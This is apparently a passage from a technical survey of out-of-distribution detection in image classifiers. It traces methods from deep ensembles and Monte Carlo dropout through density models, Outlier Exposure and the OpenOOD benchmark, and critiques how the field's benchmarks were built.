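| Airplane | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Every network is at least 95% confident about the airplane, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 on any one of them would accept it. Averaging their predictions lowers the confidence to 0.59, but the shaggy pet, a familiar image that is hard to classify, gets the same value. The two images differ in the last column, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the five entropies. This difference is zero whenever the networks all give the same probabilities, however unsure they are.

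Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined a disagreement score of this kind but used it mainly to examine individual images. Their tests on unknown classes used the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which can be high for ambiguous images as well as novel ones.

The main rival was Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) had proposed eighteen months earlier in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and averaged the outputs. If the network already uses dropout, this method requires no extra training.

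Their justification was Bayesian. A Bayesian network has a distribution over possible weights instead of one best set, and its uncertainty reflects how much the predictions from those weights vary. Far from the training data, one set of weights can give a confident answer even when others that fit the data equally well give the opposite one. Computing the distribution exactly is impractical for a deep network, but Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates it for a type of model called a deep Gaussian process.

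One of their demonstrations used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii. They trained networks on part of the record and asked for a prediction far outside it. The standard network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout left on, the prediction was still absurd, but repeated runs varied widely, so a user would have known not to trust it.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation of Monte Carlo dropout, because Bayesian uncertainty should depend on the training data, while people may choose the dropout rate without reference to the data. They thought dropout more plausibly works as a low-compute ensemble whose members share weights. If so, an ensemble of separately trained networks might do better.

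To test this on unknown classes, they trained some networks on MNIST digits and showed them notMNIST letters, trained others on house numbers and showed them CIFAR-10 images, and trained a third group on ImageNet's dogs and showed them images from its other categories. The first two tests also compared the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout. On the letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with each added network than dropout's did with each added run, and dropout remained almost completely confident about some letters. The house-number networks gave a similar result. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

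They also mixed digits and letters and measured accuracy only on images where the model's confidence exceeded a threshold. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy was low even at high thresholds, because the model gave some letters very high confidence. The ensemble did much better. They presented these results as histograms and curves, which are hard to compare with the AUROC figures that Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported for maximum softmax probability.

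Ensembles also made the classifier more accurate. On ImageNet, one network misclassified 22.2% of images, five together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%. People already knew that ensembles improved accuracy and had used them to do well in accuracy contests, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believed they were the first to investigate whether ensembles of deep networks also gave useful estimates of uncertainty.

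### Reviews and later objections

NIPS (2017) published three reviews of the ensembles paper. One reviewer said it had missed some non-Bayesian work, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. The final version cites that paper as concurrent work.

This suggests that research on uncertainty and detection was somewhat separate, but one missing citation is weak evidence, since the two papers first appeared only two months apart. The rest of the reference list is better evidence. It includes a 1994 paper by Bishop on networks that predict a mixture of possible answers, but omits his paper from the same year on novelty detection, Chow's work and OpenMax.

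Another reviewer complained that the comparison with dropout ignored running time, because one more dropout run takes far less time than training one more network. The same reviewer noted that small ensembles still beat larger numbers of dropout runs. But five networks need about five times as much computing and memory as one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) later raised a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that ensembles measure uncertainty about which known label is correct, not about whether any of them is. If a model trains on enough images of cats and dogs, the uncertainty about its weights should vanish, but airplanes would be as unfamiliar as before. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian final layer to features from a network trained on ImageNet, to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data,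 detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary layer with one set of weights.

The experiment is less decisive for deep ensembles than for final layers. Enough data can determine all the weights of a single linear layer, but deep networks can agree on every cat and dog and still disagree on other inputs, so some disagreement might remain however much familiar data they are trained on. This isn't guaranteed, because if all five networks recognize dogs by the same feature and an airplane has that feature, they will all confidently label the airplane a dog.

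### Likely images that are not typical

Density models, which Bishop had proposed for the same purpose, seemed to avoid this problem because they don't depend on class labels. By Hendrycks's account, they still performed close to chance in 2016, but by 2018 deep networks could model images well enough to generate fairly convincing new ones.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether these newer models could recognize unfamiliar images. They concentrated on a flow model called Glow. A flow is an invertible function f that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, which training pushes toward a standard bell curve p_z. The density of an image is then

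log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training adjusts f to make the training images as likely as possible.

Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

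| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of images it was trained on. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A detector that rejected low-likelihood images would therefore tend to reject CIFAR-10 images and accept house numbers.

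The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted toward higher likelihoods, so a few odd images did not cause the failure. Two other types of density model failed in the same way, as did Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Of the images tested, the CIFAR-10 model assigned the highest likelihoods to constant ones, at 0.589 bits.

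An image can have a very high density and still be unlike anything in the training set because density is different from probability. The probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and volume has a very large effect in thousands of dimensions.

Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a training image follows an independent bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. The density is highest when every value is 0. But the squares of the values in a training image add up to about 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78, so almost no training image is near that peak.

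If an unfamiliar set of images has the same mean but half the standard deviation, the squared values in each image add up to about 768, which is 29 standard deviations below the training average. These images are closer to the peak of the density than any training image, so a perfect density model gives them a higher likelihood, although hardly any training image looks like them.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar explanation for Glow. If two sets of images have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihood is approximately

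½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where Σ_p and Σ_q are the covariance matrices of the training and unfamiliar images, and H describes how the log-likelihood curves around the mean. The log-likelihood curves downward like a hill, so a set with less variance scores higher. House numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 images but a smaller variance in all three color channels. As Nalisnick and colleagues put it, they "sit inside of" CIFAR-10.

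They applied this formula to a simpler version of Glow, which stretches space by the same factor everywhere, and showed that it predicts the failure whatever weights training produces. They acknowledged that the approximation is crude, but experiments confirmed two of its other predictions. Turning an image gray raised its likelihood, and models trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers and both CIFAR datasets than to ImageNet itself.

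### Attempts to repair density models

Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, since all five assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to in-distribution images. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang, who had found the same failure independently, proposed scoring each image by its average log-likelihood across an ensemble minus the variance, a quantity called the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion. To score well, an image needs a high likelihood that varies little across the models. Like a classifier ensemble, this method gives no warning when the models all make the same mistake.

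The bell-curve example suggests another repair, rejecting images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. That would catch the unfamiliar images with a sum of squares near 768, but it would miss unfamiliar images with ordinary likelihoods. Glow models trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR images only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet's own, so this test would probably miss many of the CIFAR images. Li and colleagues add that "typical" has several definitions, that these can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them may be arbitrary.

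They also argue that better density models will not solve the problem. A detector should compare an image's likelihood under the out-distribution with its likelihood under the in-distribution, and p(x) gives only the second. p(x) also depends on how the data are recorded. Measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, changes which images have the highest density, although the images are the same.

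Their simplest example has one measurement. Familiar inputs average 0, unfamiliar ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is about 86%. A bell curve centered far to the left would be a very poor model of the familiar inputs, but it would rank inputs as less familiar the further right they are, and its AUROC would be 92%.

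This example was chosen to make the point, and the wrong model would do badly if unfamiliar inputs averaged −2 instead. But Li and colleagues found a similar conflict with real images. They fitted a bell curve to each ImageNet class in a network's feature space, as the Mahalanobis detector does. They then made the fit worse by moving the covariance toward that of uncorrelated features with equal variance, and detection steadily improved.

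Smyth's 1993 antenna system included a distribution for unknown inputs, p(x|unknown), but Smyth had to guess its shape. Images from outside the training classes can provide data to replace that guess.

### Making outliers at the edge of the data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a classifier to be unsure about such images. (The same group proposed the Mahalanobis detector a year later.) Bromley and Denker had used "rubbish" images in much the same way for reading digits. Lee's version minimizes what the paper calls the confidence loss:

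E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β E_out[KL(U ‖ P(y|x))].

The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the probability of the correct label rises. The other term measures how far the probabilities for an outlier are from U, an equal split among the classes. For a cat-dog classifier, this term is 0 if the outlier gets 0.5 for each class, 0.51 if one class gets 0.9, and 1.61 if one class gets 0.99. β sets the weight of this term.

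Choosing the outliers is difficult because nobody can collect examples of everything that is not a cat or a dog. Lee and colleagues first studied this problem with two classes of points on a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over a large square, the classifier remained overconfident in areas near the familiar points. When they drew 100 outliers from a smaller square around the familiar points, its confidence was low almost everywhere else, including parts of the large square where it had seen no outliers. Outliers close to the training data therefore seemed more useful for training than distant ones.

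Experiments with real images showed how much the choice matters. The table gives FPR95 for maximum softmax probability, with and without the extra loss.

| Trained on | Outliers used in training | Test images | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Other house numbers | 86.3% | 0.2% |
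| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN scenes | 86.0% | 89.5% |

A house-number classifier trained to make low-confidence predictions on CIFAR-10 images also made them on other photographs. A CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers almost perfectly, but this made it slightly worse at rejecting other unfamiliar images.

Lee and colleagues therefore generated outliers instead of collecting them. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator G makes images while a discriminator D learns to tell them from real ones. An ordinary generator tries to imitate the training data. Theirs also tried to make images that the classifier was unsure about. The full objective is

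min_G max_D min_θ E_in[−log P_θ(y|x)] + β E_G[KL(U ‖ P_θ(y|x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))],

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and E_G is an average over generated images. The terms with D pull the generated images toward the training data, and the term with β pushes them toward regions where the classifier is unsure. The result should be images at the edge of the data.

Training repeats three steps. It improves the discriminator, then the generator, and then the classifier, which learns its ordinary labels and an equal split on the generated images. (The paper says this must converge because the objective falls at every step, but the discriminator's step raises it.)

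With no real outliers in the training data, FPR95 on LSUN scenes fell from 86.0% to 60.9% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 53.7% to 1.1% for the house-number classifier. Accuracy on familiar images did not get worse. However, Lee and colleagues chose β and other settings using 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution dataset, so the method still depended on a sample of the unfamiliar images. They also reported the best test result for each method.

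Lee's classifier was only about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, while Liang's DenseNet of the same period reached 95%. With ordinary training, FPR95 on shrunken TinyImageNet images was 40.7% for the DenseNet and 86.4% for Lee's network. The two setups differ in several ways, but a better classifier may have improved detection more than the generated outliers did.

### Outlier Exposure

A year later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, went back to real images and used far more varied ones. For a classifier with K classes, their loss is

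E_in[−log p(y|x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x)].

The new term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the classes and the classifier's probabilities. It differs from Lee's KL term only by the constant log K, so the two terms have the same gradient, and the innovation was in the data.

For CIFAR and house-number classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small images from the web, after removing those that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. For classifiers of place photographs, the outliers came from the full ImageNet collection without the 1,000 competition categories. The method can train a classifier with outliers from the start or fine-tune one that is already trained.

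"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" tested the classifiers on datasets that were not used for training outliers, including noise, textures, scenes and small icons such as emojis. Unlike ODIN, Outlier Exposure did not need tuning on images from each test set. The table shows results for maximum softmax probability, averaged over those sets. Because the paper treats outliers as the positive class, its FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

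| Trained on | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | Familiar images flagged, ordinary training | Familiar images flagged, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

They also compared real outliers with Lee's generated ones on the same type of network. For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.1% with ordinary training, 89.6% with generated outliers and 97.2% with real ones. Varied images from the web were evidently more useful than images generated to lie near the edge of the data.

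The gains were much smaller for unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training data. Outlier Exposure barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, or a Places365 classifier detect images from 69 place categories that were not among its classes.

### Do the outliers have to resemble those seen in training?

A classifier trained on outliers may learn to recognize only the kinds it has seen. Lee's CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with house numbers as outliers, learned to recognize only those. Training on noise had a similarly limited effect on Hein's networks, which became less confident about house numbers but not about CIFAR-100 photographs.

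Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich anticipated the objection and answered that the outliers used in training need not resemble those the network meets in use. Their house-number classifier got better at detecting emojis after training with natural photographs as outliers. Likewise, according to the description of the *Outlier Exposure* code, what the network learns carries over to new distributions. In a later summary, Hendrycks gave the example of a cat-dog classifier that is shown rhinos and telephones in training and is then less confident about airplanes.

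The emoji result is good evidence that some of the learning transfers. The tests on photographs are less demanding, because a collection of 80 million web pictures probably contains many scenes and textures. The classifier may therefore have seen similar images in training, even if the test dataset is new to it.

Li and colleagues used the method again with a CIFAR-10 classifier and outliers from other ImageNet categories. It improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs.

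In a related experiment, they trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The classifier put bottles and cans in the third class but often misplaced hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Two kinds of outlier are a very poor sample of everything else, so the result doesn't show what to expect from 80 million pictures, but it helps explain why broad collections work better than narrow ones.

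Li and colleagues also found that their classifier became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and that its accuracy on altered images of the same classes fell by more than 10%. Detection scores do not measure these losses. Lee's smaller experiments had found no loss of accuracy on familiar images, but they did not test altered ones. A classifier trained to be unsure about a huge variety of pictures may also become unsure about a blurred cat, which most users would still want labeled "cat".

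Training on the same outliers can partly fix density models. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained one to give familiar images a higher likelihood than outliers by a set margin, and Nalisnick and colleagues noted that this reduced the problem with house numbers. The model's score is then no longer a pure estimate of p(x), because it also reflects how familiar images differ from the outliers. The web pictures in effect replace the flat density that Smyth had assumed for unknown faults. For photographs they are a much better guess than a flat density, but someone still has to choose the collection, and no one can tell from the familiar images alone which collection is right.

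## How classification benchmarks shaped detection research

*Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) described a surge of interest in OOD detection with deep networks and cited five papers. By 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who built the OpenOOD benchmark, had listed more than 100 papers on OOD detection or open set recognition from leading AI conferences. The five were only examples, so the two counts don't show how fast the field grew, but the second is a reliable minimum for its size.

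Zhang and colleagues made the list to show that the choice of test data was inconsistent across the papers. The new field was otherwise quite uniform, because its researchers had brought their working habits from image classification.

### Leaving accuracy alone

Detection researchers normally require a detector to leave the classifier's accuracy on familiar images unchanged. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of the task. The requirement is sensible, since few people would accept a worse classifier to get a detector. Post-hoc detectors meet it automatically, which made them easy to develop because anyone could download a trained network and try a new score on it. Of the 40 methods in OpenOOD, 20 are post-hoc.

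The requirement is weaker than it sounds. OpenOOD lists the same accuracy, 76.18%, for its main ImageNet network with every post-hoc detector, so the figure must be calculated without counting the detector's rejections as errors. At the threshold used for FPR95, a detector rejects 5% of familiar images. If the classifier had classified all of those correctly, only about 71% of familiar images would still get a correct answer.

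Test-set accuracy also doesn't measure how a model handles familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test that counted corrupted photographs, drawings and other new pictures of the ImageNet classes as in-distribution. On the more difficult OOD images, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most detectors lost more than 10 points, probably because they flagged many of the new ImageNet pictures as OOD.

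The accuracy figure is informative for methods that retrain the network, because retraining can lower it. Most of these methods lost less than a percentage point in OpenOOD, but one dropped from 86.4% to 68.1% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Researchers are still trying to limit this loss. *RankOOD* (2025) trains a network to reproduce the typical ranking of all the classes for each label, so that a picture of a dog should also score fairly high for "wolf". (OpenMax relied on a similar regularity.) This improved detection but lowered accuracy on the 200 classes to 84.7%. Denipitiyage and colleagues replaced the fixed ranking for each class with one for each image, and accuracy rose to 87.5%.

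### Using other datasets as the unfamiliar

Hendrycks and Gimpel built their OOD tests by pairing existing classification datasets, so other researchers could repeat them exactly. But two datasets can differ in many ways besides their classes, and a detector can score well by responding to any of these differences.

*Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) showed that a detector could identify the OOD sets from the ODIN paper without representing objects. The detector modeled the pixel values of CIFAR-10 with a mixture of three bell curves for each color channel.

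| OOD images | Average precision of the pixel model |
|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 99.2% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1% |
| One CIFAR-10 class left out of training | 11.2% |

The cropped LSUN scenes were an exception because most were patches of nearly uniform color. Even for these scenes, measuring how many edges each picture contained gave an average precision of about 87.5%.

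The last row shows the kind of test Ahmed and Courville recommended. They trained networks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the tenth as the unknown, repeating this for every class. The unknown images therefore came from the same source as the familiar ones. Chance is 10%, since one image in ten is unknown, so the pixel model had learned almost nothing useful. Maximum softmax probability averaged 34.9% and ODIN 36.6%. The hardest class was "automobile", at 14.1% for maximum softmax probability, perhaps because the network confidently classified cars as trucks.

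They argued that a detector should flag changes in meaning and tolerate others, such as a different camera or file compression. Which changes matter depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that recognizes objects should label it a bed. They also proposed finer tests, such as leaving one of six kinds of spider out of training, where maximum softmax probability scored 21.2% against a chance level of 16.7%.

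Splitting a dataset's classes into known and new ones is a much better test of whether a detector can detect new objects, but a small dataset leaves few classes on either side. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection. As a compromise, they paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, for example, because both come from the same larger collection.

Many images in the borrowed datasets also showed familiar objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each dataset that researchers commonly used as OOD for ImageNet and counted those showing an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

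| OOD test set | Images containing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| The 360 categories used to test OpenMax | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class happened to be in the picture. One photograph of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, had oranges in the background. A strong network recognized the oranges, which counted as an error, while a weaker network was credited with rejecting the image because it labeled the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence.

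Contamination of this kind made detectors look worse than they were, especially the better ones. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. The borrowed datasets therefore led researchers to underestimate some progress, though they exaggerated progress elsewhere.

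They then built a replacement, NINCO, by checking 5,879 images one at a time. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a larger one with 31,807 images from 637 classes. They took the images from the full ImageNet collection so that the style would match, and spent about 26 hours removing mislabeled pictures and ambiguous classes, such as "violin" and "viola", which are nearly impossible to tell apart in a photograph.

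The researchers ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, a more ordinary test set, the best newer detector had an AUROC 5.5 points higher than maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-OOD, the same detector was 0.3 points lower, and no detector was more than 0.9 points higher. The newer methods apparently owed much of their advantage to differences in style. For example, two of them scored a photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, that figure fell to about 61%, although the classifier still identified it correctly with 98% confidence.

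The result may not extend to all networks or all objects. The dataset excludes all living things because ImageNet's categories for them overlap heavily, whereas more than half of NINCO's classes are species. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most detectors using the network's features clearly beat maximum softmax probability on NINCO when the network was a transformer pretrained on a larger set of ImageNet categories. They did not find a consistent advantage across other networks.

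### Small images with few classes

MNIST and CIFAR images are tiny, so researchers could train many networks on them and repeat experiments with little compute. The results did not reliably predict how methods would perform on larger problems.

Shafaei and colleagues compared detectors on datasets ranging from MNIST to photographs 96 pixels on a side. On the simplest images, measuring the raw-pixel distance to the nearest training images worked at least as well as the deep learning methods. On the larger images, that method's accuracy fell toward chance, and the others averaged between 60% and 78%, where guessing gives 50%. Most methods also did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, though the images in both are the same size. They concluded that the number of classes mattered more than the number of pixels.

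Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) explained in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* why having many classes is a problem for maximum softmax probability. ImageNet has dozens of similar dog breeds, and a network that assigns nearly all its probability to dogs may still split it among several breeds, which lowers the maximum. They proposed using the largest logit instead.

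Suppose a 1,000-class network gives a familiar dog logits of 12, 12 and 11 for three breeds and 0 for everything else. The dog's maximum softmax probability is 0.42. An unfamiliar object with one logit of 8 and the rest at 0 gets 0.75, so this score ranks the object as more familiar than the dog. Using the largest logit instead ranks them correctly, since the dog's is 12 and the object's is 8.

On CIFAR-10, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit barely changed the average AUROC, which went from 90.08% to 90.22%. Researchers who tested it only on CIFAR-10 would have had little reason to pursue it. With a network trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365, the same change raised the average by almost 10 points.

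| OOD images, Places365 network | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Textures | 65% | 79% |
| Noise with two pixel values | 89% | 93% |
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% |
| 69 other categories of scene | 61% | 64% |
| Average | 76.0% | 85.8% |

However, about half of the average gain comes from the blobs. The gain was 3 points on the new scene categories, the closest thing here to Ahmed and Courville's test.

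Hendrycks and colleagues also questioned a more basic feature of the classification format, the single label per image, which treats the whole image as either familiar or unfamiliar. A street scene can be ordinary except for one strange object in the road. They inserted such objects into a driving simulator, so that the lighting on each object matched the scene, and tested whether detectors could mark the unfamiliar pixels. If they had pasted cut-out objects into photographs, which would have been easier, detectors could have found the objects by their edges and shadows.

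### Competing on tables of AUROC

AUROC let researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, and a table of AUROCs looks much like the accuracy tables that classification papers already used. Shafaei and colleagues complained that four metrics and many pairs of datasets produced tables too large to interpret. Authors could then claim a record on one metric in a narrow setting. Shafaei and colleagues instead used accuracy at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They tested on equal numbers of each, which removes the usual objection that accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger, and required each method to choose its own threshold.

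An average score can also hide failures that would matter a lot in use. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, including plain black ones, which a broken or covered camera could easily produce. With one modern network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and gray image. Three of the detectors that did well on photographs each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

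The same researchers recommended publishing results for each unfamiliar class. For example, their best detector on NINCO accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which its network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it classified as bagels. An average across classes would hide the error rate on seals, which would matter to someone building a wildlife camera.

### Tuning on the test's own outliers

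Liang's and Lee's groups chose their detectors' settings using images from the same OOD datasets they tested on. Classification researchers routinely tune on held-out images from the test distribution, which is correct for a classifier because its future inputs should come from that distribution too. Tuning detectors this way made it easy to choose settings that have no obvious correct value, but it can't show how well a detector will work on kinds of images nobody anticipated.

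Shafaei and colleagues proposed a scheme with three datasets. A researcher trains on the first, uses the second as examples of unfamiliar images when choosing the threshold and other settings, and then measures accuracy on the first and third. For example, a detector for the cat-dog classifier might be tuned on house numbers and tested on airplanes. Shafaei and colleagues repeated this for every compatible combination of datasets, running 308 experiments for each method.

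An ordinary classifier trained to separate the first dataset from the second showed what the older procedure missed. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets but averaged 68% accuracy on the third.

ODIN was the best method on the larger images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%. Accuracy is a stricter measure than AUROC, because a detector can rank images well and still lose accuracy when the threshold it learned on one dataset doesn't suit another. Real users have the same problem, so the stricter measure seems fair. Shafaei and colleagues also found that Monte Carlo dropout beat deep ensembles, which contradicts the ensembles paper. They suspected that the adversarial training they had used for the ensembles was the cause.

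### What OpenOOD standardized

In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues gave the field a common set of rules by fixing the training data, the networks and the OOD test sets. They trained each smaller network three times to show how much results vary by chance. They removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also set aside images for tuning, and required any outliers used in training to come from different categories than those in the test sets. For ImageNet, the tuning images are a held-out part of OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets, so the tuning and test data are less completely separated.

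OpenOOD results appear on a public leaderboard, which later papers use for comparison. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports its results in OpenOOD's format and takes many of the scores for competing methods from the leaderboard.

For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD divides out-of-distribution images into near and far by content, with other objects counted as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet covers so many subjects that dividing by content was hard, so OpenOOD classified a dataset as near if existing detectors did badly on it.

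That rule has an awkward consequence, because detectors also do badly on contaminated data. One of the two near sets for ImageNet is SSB-hard, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 41.6% of images. A detector that recognized every familiar object and rejected everything else would rank those images no lower than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its AUROC on SSB-hard would be only about 79%, and its average over the two near sets about 90%. (OpenOOD uses 980 of the 1,000 SSB-hard categories, so the exact limit may differ slightly.)

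### How much newer detectors have gained

The table gives OpenOOD's AUROC results for several detectors. ASH is a post-hoc method from 2022 that discards most of the values in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% / 90.7% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| OpenMax | 87.6% / 89.6% | 74.8% / 89.3% |
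| Maximum logit | 87.5% / 91.1% | 76.5% / 89.6% |
| Nearest neighbors in feature space | 90.6% / 93.0% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 95.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | not tested |

On ImageNet, ASH scored 10.5 points higher than the 2016 baseline on far images but only 2.2 points higher on near ones. On CIFAR-10, it scored more than 12 points below the baseline on both near and far images. Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every benchmark, and suggested that progress on near images had been slower partly because earlier researchers had designed their methods around far ones. Their best result on near images for ImageNet, 82.2%, combined ASH with a network trained on artificially varied images, a technique other researchers had developed to make classifiers more robust.

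The most recent results, from November 2026, show the same unevenness. Denipitiyage and colleagues compared ordinary training with their ranking method, scoring both by the top logit minus the average of the others. This score ranks images exactly as ODIN does at a very high temperature without the nudge. The figures are FPR95, so lower is better.

| Training set | Near, ordinary training | Near, ranking method | Far, ordinary training | Far, ranking method |
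|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.3% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 54.8% | 51.6% | 32.9% | 29.1% |

The method halved the error on CIFAR-10 but barely reduced it on CIFAR-100. *RankOOD* lists 54.8% on the near sets and 35.4% on the far sets for maximum softmax probability, using the same ImageNet OOD sets. Ten years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed their baseline, a leading method still accepts about half of the near-OOD images as in-distribution, though contamination in SSB-hard accounts for part of that.

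### Catching errors or catching novelty

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) objected to the basis of these scores. People add a monitor to a drone or a surgical robot to stop wrong predictions. They considered OOD detection an unnecessary stand-in for this goal, because researchers have labeled test images and can check directly which predictions are wrong. They proposed calling an input "out of model scope" if the particular network gets it wrong, wherever the input came from. Jaeger and colleagues made a closely related objection.

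To measure how well OOD detection works as a stand-in for detecting a network's errors, researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true source of every image. They tested it with two networks and 27 OOD datasets, nine with new classes, nine with altered images and nine with adversarial images. On the new classes, where the detector should do best, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. On altered and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

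The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a cat-dog classifier with a 5% error rate on pets sees 1,000 pets and 1,000 airplanes, it makes 1,050 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of them. If only one image in a hundred shows an airplane, the detector catches about one error in six. Unfamiliar images are probably much rarer in most applications than in these tests, so the objection is stronger than it appears from the published figure.

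Changing the goal also changes which detector ranks first. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky scored their nine detectors on catching errors as well as new classes, and maximum softmax probability came first on every dataset. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had beaten it by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but lost by 2.8 points at detecting errors. They found from the rankings that the maximum logit was no better at giving new classes low scores, but gave higher scores to familiar images that the classifier had got wrong. This raises the usual AUROC because those images count as in-distribution, but a safety monitor should give them low scores.

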